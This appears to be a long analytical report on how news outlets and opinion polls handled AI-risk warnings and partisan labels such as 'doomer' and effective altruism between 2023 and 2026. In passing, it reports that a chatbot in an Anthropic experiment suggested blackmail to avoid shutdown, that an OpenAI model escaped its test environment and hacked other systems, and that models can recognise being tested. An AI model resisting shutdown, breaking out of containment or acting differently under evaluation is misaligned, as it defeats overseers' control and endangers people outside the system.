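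The most relevant study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), sorts reported harms into seven kinds of risk and compares American outlets by political leaning. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same team, covers more countries. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examines the lesson each story conveys. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines tone, and *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examines who gets quoted.

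| Study | Outlets | Period | Articles | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 115 news sites in the US, UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa | January 2022 to October 2024 | 31,252 | GPT-4o, with human checks |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 168 news sites | January 2022 to October 2024 | 42,853 | GPT-4o, with human checks |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East | January 2022 to September 2024 | 12,924, including 4,000 not mainly about AI | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with human checks |
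| Vicsek and colleagues | *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* | July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 | Three graduate students, by hand |
| Barakat | *The New York Times* | January to March 2024 | Not stated | Counts of people quoted, plus close reading |

None of these samples extends past October 2024, so of the five conflicts they can cover only Altman's firing.

Extinction was a minor subject in the news coverage that two studies examined. In the 27-country study, existential risk ranked fifth of six categories and made up 6.7% to 9.0% of risk coverage in some regions. In the six-country study, 20.0% of the American articles dealt with safety failures and limitations, but that category also includes ordinary unreliability, such as chatbot safeguards that users can easily break.

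Allaham and colleagues found no politicised language in coverage of AI safety failures, though right-leaning American outlets used it on other AI topics. When those outlets covered misuse, they wrote about plans to "make AI woke", and when they covered discrimination, they complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. On safety failures, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that don't work well. Culture-war framing of AI was therefore already common by 2024, but it was mostly about what chatbots produce, and conservative readers could still find extinction warnings in their own outlets without a partisan label.

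Some of that evidence is thin. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, and the finding about language is based on examples rather than a count. The researchers could collect only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news.

Coverage of risk also became less specific. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a shift towards warnings after ChatGPT's launch, with more mentions of "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that did not explain the danger. Readers can't look for evidence about an unspecified danger, so they can judge the warning by who gives it and little else.

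Piper and Pearman offer an alternative to David Sacks's theory that "propaganda money" made Americans distrust AI. North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than stories elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was. North American outlets were more negative in general. The researchers estimate that 33.1% of these outlets' AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of their articles on other subjects. Much of the caution may therefore come from the habits of American journalism rather than from donors. However, an article can be negative because it reports a real danger from AI, so the adjustment may also remove some genuine concern.

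Most of these results depend on language models reading the articles, so broad patterns are safer to rely on than small differences. Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against 300 harms that people had classified, and it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Piper and Pearman found only low to moderate agreement between their two models' rankings of keywords, though human judges considered most of the keywords relevant.

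### Who gets quoted

According to Barakat, 67% of the people *The New York Times* quoted about AI in early 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Reporters usually treated them as the experts on what AI can do, and presented academics and campaigners as sceptics whatever they claimed. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

Other studies also show business people among the main voices in AI news. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined coverage from November 2020 to November 2022 in a quality newspaper and a tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Business people and scientists were both prominent, and most of the coverage presented AI as progress or as an economic benefit. An older study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry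 Experts?*, found that academics made up about 17% of sources in AI news.

Vicsek and colleagues found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This doesn't prove the quotations caused the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch would naturally call its maker. But it gives readers good reason to want to know who is speaking and what that person sells.

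### Five articles that discuss the labels

Individual articles can show details the larger studies did not record. The five below come from national news organisations. Roberts wrote about Altman's firing, Albergotti and Roytburg about the White House's accusations in autumn 2025, and Scribner about the September 2026 campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* story from April 2026, is about funding for videos that warn about AI. None deals with the Pentagon dispute or the MisAnthropic Statement. An unaffiliated expert here is someone with relevant knowledge who doesn't work for an AI company, a safety group or the administration.

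| Article | Technical claim | Evidence for or against it | Label and who used it | Unaffiliated expert | Motive as a reason to disbelieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, 2023 | None | None | "EA, decel, AI safety coup" (Brian Armstrong); effective altruism (Roberts) | None | None, though Roberts recalls the FTX fraud |
| Albergotti, 2025 | AI may learn to improve itself | Arguments on both sides, no test results | "Fear-mongering" (Sacks); "accelerationists" (Albergotti) | None on the claim | Sacks's charge, which Albergotti rejects |
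| Roytburg, 2025 | AI might cause extinction, in general terms | AI developers' estimates, at second hand | "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Sacks) | None on the claim | Sacks's charge, with a reply |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026 | AI may evade human control and cause extinction | An experiment with a chatbot; a general statement about expert opinion | "Doomers" (industry-backed political groups) | One, on politics only | The charge that regulation would favour Anthropic, with a reply |
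| Scribner, 2026 | AI may escape control and cause a catastrophe | None | Effective altruism (the Pentagon, Sacks) | None | Ideology, in a quotation from Emil Michael |

These five articles were chosen to show what reporters can do with a label, not how the press as a whole used labels. All five are partly about the labels, so each was likely to include one, and two come from *Fortune*.

None of the reports quotes an unaffiliated AI researcher on whether the warning is true. Albergotti came closest to examining the claim. He pointed out that AI still made basic mistakes on simple tasks, which supported Sacks's expectation of gradual progress, and then explained why Jack Clark thought it was too early to draw that conclusion. This part is useful even to readers who disagreed with Albergotti about Anthropic's sincerity. He also cited two AI safety commentators and a Federal Reserve governor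 who doubted that anyone knew how AI would turn out.

The *Post* story mentioned an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It also said that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger" to humanity, but named no expert or survey. That doesn't contradict the 2023 survey in which many AI researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, because a danger can be serious without being imminent. A reader could easily miss the distinction.

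Some of the gaps have good explanations. Roberts wrote on the Monday after the firing, when the directors had made no technical claim for him to test. However, the headline called the affair "another black eye for effective altruism", and his doubts about the movement's role appeared only in the body of the article. Scribner wrote a short explainer about a movement, which can be accurate without assessing any model. But readers who wanted to know whether AI might escape control got only a statement of the worry and Trump's reply that it was a hoax, with nothing to help them choose between the two.

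### From the warning to the label

Reports of Jacob Coxon's resignation began with his warning. On 9 September 2026, Nolan (2026) put Coxon's accusation in the headline *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, and Chivers (2026) did the same in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. The news agency AFP used "playing" where Coxon wrote "gambling", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). None of these headlines called him a doomer or an effective altruist. Nolan's summary added that senior staff still at Anthropic had endorsed Coxon's view, which helped corroborate it.

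The headlines also left out the claim that outsiders could most easily check, that models can recognise when someone is testing them. "Gambling with our lives" is more memorable, but no experiment could settle it. News reports can also obscure who made a claim. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic "admits that it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI". Evan Hubinger had written something very similar in a post of his own, but a reader of the summary would take it for the company's position.

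Two weeks after Nolan's report, *Fortune* published Forlini's article, which named effective altruism in its headline. By then, the administration had made the movement newsworthy. The warning still received coverage. On the day Axios ran Scribner's explainer, *Time* published "The AI Tipping Point" (Perrigo, 2026), a cover story about the industry's growing alarm.

Labels can also be flattering. Coverage of the MisAnthropic Statement emphasized who had signed it. Constantin's summary began with "Nobel and Turing winners", and Frank's headline said that leading minds in AI were warning against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety had encouraged this by describing the signatories in its press release as "a rare coalition of prominent figures". A Turing Award for AI research is relevant to a technical claim about AI, and a Nobel Prize in physics is much less so, but neither is evidence of whether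 Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, which readers could learn from the pledges themselves.

### Why labels are easier to report

Conflicts within and between AI companies attracted news coverage. The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* shows that American cable channels paid the most attention to OpenAI when its board removed Altman. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, in which João Magalhães and Rik Smit describe AI news as a "technological drama" about struggles for power. Barakat found that *The New York Times* cast pairs of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, as heroes and villains.

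News reports that present a dispute as a drama need motives for the people involved, and motives are quick to report. Sacks's accusation against Anthropic was a single post on X, which a reporter could quote within minutes and balance with a reply from Clark. Checking whether a model detects that it is being tested requires access to the model, suitable experiments and someone who can interpret the results. METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 risk assessment didn't appear until October. Daily reporters can't wait that long, and by the time the results are available, the argument is usually about something else.

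Reporters covered Altman's firing on deadline, without an established explanation. By that Saturday afternoon, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) already had a "leading theory" in the headline of *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* presented doomerism as the established cause. Columbia Journalism Review later set out several competing theories, including one that OpenAI had made a sudden technical advance. Sources soon cast doubt on that advance. A theory about Helen Toner's motives was harder to dismiss because she did have ties to effective altruism, though their importance was in question.

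Reporters also quote social media posts in which the industry talks about itself, and an article built from those posts takes on their choice of subject. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) studies posts on X and LinkedIn from the weeks around Altman's firing. It argues that the industry turned attention to AI's distant future in ways that belittled criticism of its own present conduct.

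*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and drew on interviews with 57 AI professionals. It identifies three main debates about AI, one of which is whether to slow it down or speed it up, and warns that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on particular frames. A researcher who wants faster work on medicine and slower work on self-improving AI doesn't fit easily on either side.

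These habits plausibly explain what the articles contain, but none of the studies tested that explanation. A good test would compare how often newsrooms with and without specialist science reporters asked an independent researcher to assess the same warning.

### Explaining a label also spreads it

Effective altruism was so little known that many readers probably first heard of it from an article about why Trump's officials disliked it. Forlini asked whether the attacks would neutralise effective altruism or give it "the biggest platform it's ever had". The attacks could do both, by making the movement better known but less trusted.

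Reporters can also adopt a label while reporting on it. Forlini first put "AI doomerism" in quotation marks, as a term people used for the fear of extinction, but a few paragraphs later used the word without them. Scribner also used the label as his own wording when he wrote that Trump had "bashed AI doomers". The phrase "people who warn of AI catastrophe" is longer but neutral.

An explainer can also limit the damage. Scribner mentioned that the Amodeis have not called themselves effective altruists, which officials had left out. Roytburg included Matthew Adelstein's reply that a risk does not become less serious because wealthy people agree that it is serious. But those corrections appear in the body of the articles, and Roytburg's headline repeated Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", so people who read only the headline saw the label without the reply.

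### Funding as legitimate news

Journalists have good reason to report who pays for AI warnings, despite complaints that they write too much about it. The *Post* reported that ControlAI, a British safety group, had attracted just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another safety group, said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. Viewers who hear a favourite science presenter warn about AI have good reason to want to know if a campaign group paid for the episode.

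People who give warnings also get more attention when they exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that his video about the blackmail experiment had flopped at first. It reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The new title was based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, but he chose it because it was more frightening. A reporter who left out that choice would be hiding something relevant to Spartz's credibility.

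People's affiliations can also give them a reason to stay silent. Daniel Kokotajlo told the *Post* that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies. Readers need to know about such ties to judge reassurances as well as warnings.

The same disclosure should apply to critics of the warnings and to the press. Roytburg described Sacks's close ties to venture capital and asked his firm for comment. The *Post* named Meta and OpenAI as backers of the political groups that call safety advocates doomers, and disclosed its own content partnership with OpenAI. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the paper that money on both sides had polarised the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

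Reporting on funding misleads readers when it replaces reporting on the claim. A reporter covering the ControlAI videos could identify who paid for them and also ask a researcher without ties to either side whether the blackmail experiment supports the videos' claims. Checking the claims takes longer, but readers can't learn anything about the chatbot from the funding alone.

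## What polls show about party, trust and concern

In September 2026 many Americans first read about a movement that their president's officials disliked. The damage the label could do depends partly on how many people recognised it. Pollsters can measure that, as well as whether Republicans and Democrats moved apart on AI and whether people who distrust AI companies also dismiss the danger from AI. It is much harder for pollsters to find out why people changed their minds.

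### How many people knew what effective altruism was

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% of adults would say they had heard of effective altruism if shown it in a list of terms. But 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally neutral advocacy", a term on the list that the researchers had invented, so many of the 12% had probably just recognised two ordinary words.

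The researchers therefore asked people who said they understood the term to explain it, and rejected definitions copied from the internet. They found that 1% to 2% of adults knew what effective altruism was by the looser of two marking standards, and less than 1% by the stricter one. Far more people had heard of FTX (16%) and Sam Bankman-Fried (20%), although both figures had fallen slightly since 2024.

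Rethink Priorities has ties to the effective altruism movement. It published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum and pointed out which groups the movement might still win over. These ties give little reason to doubt the awareness figure, since a sympathetic pollster would have preferred a higher one. The figures on attitudes need more caution. People who had not heard of effective altruism read a short, friendly description of it, and 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively. A critic's description would surely have drawn a less favorable response.

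Some Republicans evidently liked the idea behind the movement less than Democrats did, even before anyone told them it belonged to the other side. After reading the same description, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were positive, and Republicans' opinion had dropped more than most groups' since the summer of 2024. These respondents had never heard of the movement, and White House officials did not start attacking it until months later.

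The attacks of September 2026 must have made the term "effective altruism" better known, but nobody seems to have published a new measure of awareness. The nearest thing is an article by Peter Singer, the philosopher whose argument about distant strangers inspired the movement. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. Singer gives no figure, and the claim doesn't show how many people know the tenets. Even if awareness had grown tenfold since early 2025, at least four in five Americans still could not have explained the term.

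This limits the effect the EA label could have had on its own, especially before September. It matters less for "woke" and "radical left", which were already familiar. A Trump supporter could also tell from a slogan such as "Americanism, not effective altruism" which side to take without learning anything about the movement.

### Worry about extinction since 2023

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November, the Monday on which OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, the share had fallen slightly, to 43% of 1,989 adults. Most people had heard little about effective altruists on OpenAI's board by then.

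Worry then fell further. In a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race. Gallup (2026) asked a different question and found a similar dip. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

The figures by political outlook come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares 2023 with September 2026. The concern gap here is the share of liberals who were worried minus the share of conservatives who were.

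| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |
| Concern gap, in points | −3 | +17 | +20 |

The gap moved by 20 points, and the rise among liberals accounts for 19 of them. Sampling error can't easily explain a change that large. In a poll with 300 people in each camp, the margin of error would be about eight points on the gap and about 11 on a change between two such polls. The three-point gap in 2023 and the one-point fall among conservatives could both be sampling error.

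The share of conservatives worried about extinction did not fall, which counts against the simplest account of how the labels worked, that attacks on "doomers" persuaded worried conservatives to stop worrying. But conservatives might have become more worried if nobody had attacked the warnings. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and some of them hacked outside companies. If those events would otherwise have raised concern by 19 points among both liberals and conservatives, 63% or 64% of conservatives would have been worried by September 2026, and something held the figure down by about 20 points. The table can't distinguish this from the possibility that the events would have raised concern only among liberals, in which case nothing held conservatives back.

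It also compares groups rather than tracking individuals. Someone who identified as a moderate in 2023 and a liberal in 2026 could change both groups' figures without changing their mind about AI.

### The parties had already moved

Some of the divergence predates the attacks on Anthropic. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. According to Tech Brew (2025), the share of Republicans who said they were more concerned was about 15 points higher than the share of Democrats in 2021 and 2023. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that this gap had closed by June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. Since 2023, the share who were more concerned had risen from 46% to 51% among Democrats and fallen nine points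 to 50% among Republicans.

Most of the change in the Pew series came from Republicans, while nearly all of the change in YouGov's came from liberals. The questions differ enough that both results can be right. A person may like today's chatbots and still fear what later systems could do. Frequent AI users show a similar split. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of them were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used it. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, against 54% of non-users.

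McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% of Americans surveyed by Pew were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and June 2026. But over those three years, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. If young adults are also more liberal, part of the apparent difference between parties may be a difference between generations. Comparing young Republicans with young Democrats would help to separate the two.

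By early 2026 there was a modest party gap in concern about extinction. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were. The question covered nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others. But most of the interviewing period came before 27 February, when Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

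The gap between the parties did not clearly widen in the months after that post. Annenberg, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. In the first survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country to be negative. In the second, the figures were 41% and 36%. The first survey began ten days before Trump's post and ended three weeks after it, so it doesn't cleanly measure opinion before the post. Still, if the quarrel with the Pentagon had turned many Republicans against warnings about AI in general, the gap should have grown by the summer, but it shrank by two points.

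Republicans in the Annenberg surveys also moved towards restricting AI. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it rose from 53% to 58%, which could be chance. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39% to 54%, which is much harder to explain by chance. The administration, which wanted AI built quickly, faced growing opposition to data centres among its own voters.

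### Polls from September 2026

Five polls have party or voter breakdowns. Two are from the spring and three are from September, when the administration was campaigning against effective altruism. From 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development, and it asked a similar question in a second poll three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, so Trump made his "hoax" telephone call in the middle of it. Public First, a London firm that shares its name with the American campaign group, questioned 2,064 adults online. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

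The weekend after the slogan appeared, *The Economist* and YouGov asked how serious AI's risks were. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans answered "very serious".

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% held this view. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

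| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 9–11 May | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| Politico | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | +10 |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
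| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The rows about pace are the most suggestive. The Democratic figure was almost the same in late September as in May, while the Republican figure was 12 to 14 points lower. Trump spent part of that September arguing against a slowdown, and Republicans who agreed with him would have had a reason to stop saying AI was moving too fast.

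The polls recruited respondents differently, though. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys, while AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. This difference would matter less if it affected both parties equally, because then the Democratic figure should have dropped too, but the effect may differ by party.

In May, 69% of independents thought AI was moving too fast, almost exactly the same share as Republicans. In the September poll on serious risks, independents were eight points below Democrats and 16 above Republicans. If the only change had been that Democrats became more alarmed, independents should still have been close to Republicans. The comparison again mixes two questions, so it only hints that something was holding Republicans back.

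Republicans were still worried about AI, however. In a Politico poll taken the same week that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, three in five Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too fast, but about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

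People can agree that humans should stay in charge of AI without giving anything up, but slowing AI down involves a tradeoff with US leadership, which the two parties value differently. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. A Republican could accept every warning about loss of control and still oppose slowing down for fear of China. His answer to the pace question would then reflect his view of the policy rather than of who gave the warning.

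Support for a slowdown also depends on the choices a pollster offers. Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause, including 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted development slowed rather than stopped, an option Politico's question did not include.

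### Afraid of AI and suspicious of the companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 3% trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, while 74% trusted them not so much or not at all. And 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

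In those figures, 73% are concerned and 74% are distrustful. The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% must be both, and the true overlap is probably larger. Similarly, at least 60% must both distrust the leaders and want independent standards. Millions of Americans evidently distrusted AI executives but believed a warning those executives were giving.

This gives some reason to doubt that attacking Amodei's or Altman's honesty would make the public relaxed about AI. But Quinnipiac's headline figures don't show whether distrust made people more or less worried. To tell, one would need to know whether people who trusted the leaders were more or less concerned than those who didn't.

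Politico's poll came closer to testing the charge that the warnings were commercially motivated. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem powerful or important. Taken with Quinnipiac's result, this suggests that many people thought the leaders were sincere about the danger and still didn't trust them. That position is reasonable, because someone can believe that AI leaders truly fear what they are building and still not want them to build it.

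Distrust of the companies can also be explained without a scandal or a label. When an earlier CBS News poll asked why companies were encouraging people to use AI, large majorities chose gaining power for themselves and replacing human workers. Neither motive has much to do with exaggerating the risk of extinction. In an interview for the AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch gave his own job as his main concern, then mentioned the film *Terminator*. Anthropic's credibility had no obvious connection to either worry.

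Trust also changed along party lines. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a 2024 survey with one conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, the week before Trump's attack on Anthropic. The figures are the shares of respondents with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
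|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the parties swapped positions on trust in the government. Their views of AI companies, nearly identical in 2024, were 12 points apart by early 2026. Republicans had come to distrust the companies less, even though Sacks had spent the previous autumn accusing Anthropic, one of the best known, of fear-mongering. Most respondents probably weren't thinking of Anthropic when they answered. They may have thought of the executives who appeared beside Trump, or of no company in particular.

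Other polls also show that Republicans warmed to the industry. Fox News (2026) found in April that 53% of Republican voters, and 57% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Even more independents, 64%, also viewed it unfavourably, so disliking AI hardly marked someone as a Democrat. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but had since split.

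Neither party gained much public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. But only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted.

### Why the parties moved apart

Real incidents are the obvious explanation for the rise in worry. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and insiders such as Coxon and Hubinger had said publicly that they feared for everyone's lives. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also grew in Britain after the same warnings. British people were not choosing sides between Trump and Anthropic, so that American quarrel can't fully explain the rise.

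Incidents explain the gap less well, because conservatives could read about them as easily as liberals. The two camps may have read different accounts, or drawn different conclusions from the same ones. If an AI agent hacked a system, one person might take it as proof that companies are losing control, and another as proof that America needs better AI than its enemies.

Attitudes to the president fit the timing of more of these shifts. Republican concern in the Pew series had fallen by June 2025, four months before Sacks attacked Anthropic, and the parties had swapped positions on trust in the government before the Pentagon dispute became public. A change of president also gives liberals a sensible reason to worry more about the same technology. If controlling AI depends partly on the government, people who think the government has become reckless should also think AI has become more dangerous.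 This could produce a large increase in concern among liberals and none among conservatives, as in YouGov's figures, even if nobody was following a party's instructions.

The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly. Anderson and Bishop compare 2023 with 2025, so Republican concern may have begun to fall while Joe Biden was still president. Left and right also differ over AI in countries with other leaders. NatCen (2025) found in the British Social Attitudes survey that people with right-wing views tended to see more benefit in a range of AI uses. American conservatives might have become more favorable to AI under any Republican president, or because they trust private business more.

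The timing of changes in opinion before September 2026 is the weakest evidence that the labels had an effect. Hardly anyone knew what effective altruism was, the gap between the parties in how much harm they expected from AI didn't grow after Trump called Anthropic "woke", and Republicans were becoming less suspicious of AI companies. The March poll on military use of AI did show a deep party divide, but the question was who should set the rules for the armed forces, not whether AI was dangerous.

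September is different in that the two widest gaps in the table come from the fortnight after Trump's telephone call, and the Republican figure on pace was lower than in the spring. This is roughly what one would expect if the campaign had worked, but in the same few days Republicans could hear that the warnings were a hoax, that effective altruists were behind them, that a slowdown would help China, and that Trump opposed one. A voter who likes Trump might have changed her answer on hearing only the last of these. The polls taken that month can't be used to distinguish her from someone who was put off by the words "effective altruism".

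Wording accounts for some of the differences between polls. In September alone, the party gap ranged from almost nothing on human control to 24 points on "very serious" risks. The gap depends a lot on which answers are counted. In Politico's poll, the share of Americans who see a risk of destruction is 63% if "moderate" is included and 37% if it isn't. Similarly, a count of "very serious" answers leaves out Republicans who call the risks "somewhat serious", though they may be worried. YouGov's question about the end of humanity is also ambiguous, because people who say they are concerned could mean that they think it likely or just that it would be terrible.

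None of that easily explains a 20-point change in one company's comparison over three years. If liberals and conservatives misread the question in 2023, they presumably misread it in 2026 as well. Wording is a good reason not to treat the rows of the table as one series, but it gives little reason to doubt that the gap is real.

Most plausibly, incidents and warnings raised concern generally, and people's feelings about the president and his party affected how much it rose in each camp. The labels may also have had some effect in September. The size of that effect is a guess, but a small one seems more likely than a large one because most Trump voters were still worried.

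Better polling could narrow the estimate of how much the labels mattered. A pollster could ask the same people in August and October how worried they were about AI, and also ask what they had heard about effective altruism. If worry fell more among Republicans who had heard the attacks than among those who hadn't, the labels would look more important. But people who hear such attacks mostly follow politics closely, so they would also have heard that Trump opposed a slowdown. Separating the two effects requires an experiment in which researchers choose at random who sees the label.

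The polls also do not show that public concern leads to action. Support for independent safety standards was 86%, which few proposals in American politics reach, while the administration was telling companies that it preferred cooperation to regulation. One reason may be that few voters choose a candidate because of AI. In a discussion of voter polling for The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the public treat AI as a pressing issue and worried that it would take a crisis.

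## Experiments on whether the speaker changes belief

When researchers randomly assign people to hear different speakers, then apart from the speaker, the groups differ only by chance. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment in which speakers with different labels gave the same warning about AI. The closest test is a set of focus groups from the summer of 2026, and several randomised studies cover parts of the question.

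### Company chiefs and a real incident

Engagious, a firm that tests persuasive messages, ran two rounds of "dial tests", in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. The firm recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious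 reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that warnings of future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

Conservatives may have rejected the July warning because of who gave it, or because they dislike appeals to authority whoever the authority is. The August script does not settle which, because it replaced the appeal to authority with an event instead of changing the speakers. If the speakers were the reason, it is unclear which label put conservatives off. Musk had worked for Trump, so an audience that judged speakers by political camp should have found his name reassuring. Suspicion of commercial motives fits a little better, since all three men run AI companies, but liberals heard the same three names and were fairly convinced.

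Engagious also made other changes to the script. In August it added an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not worked, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the scripts, so the August participants may also have been easier to persuade.

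The groups were probably small too, though Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. If each of the four kinds of group had 25 members, each round would have had 50 conservatives. The margin of error for the difference between rounds in the share of conservatives who found the script convincing would then be about 20 percentage points.

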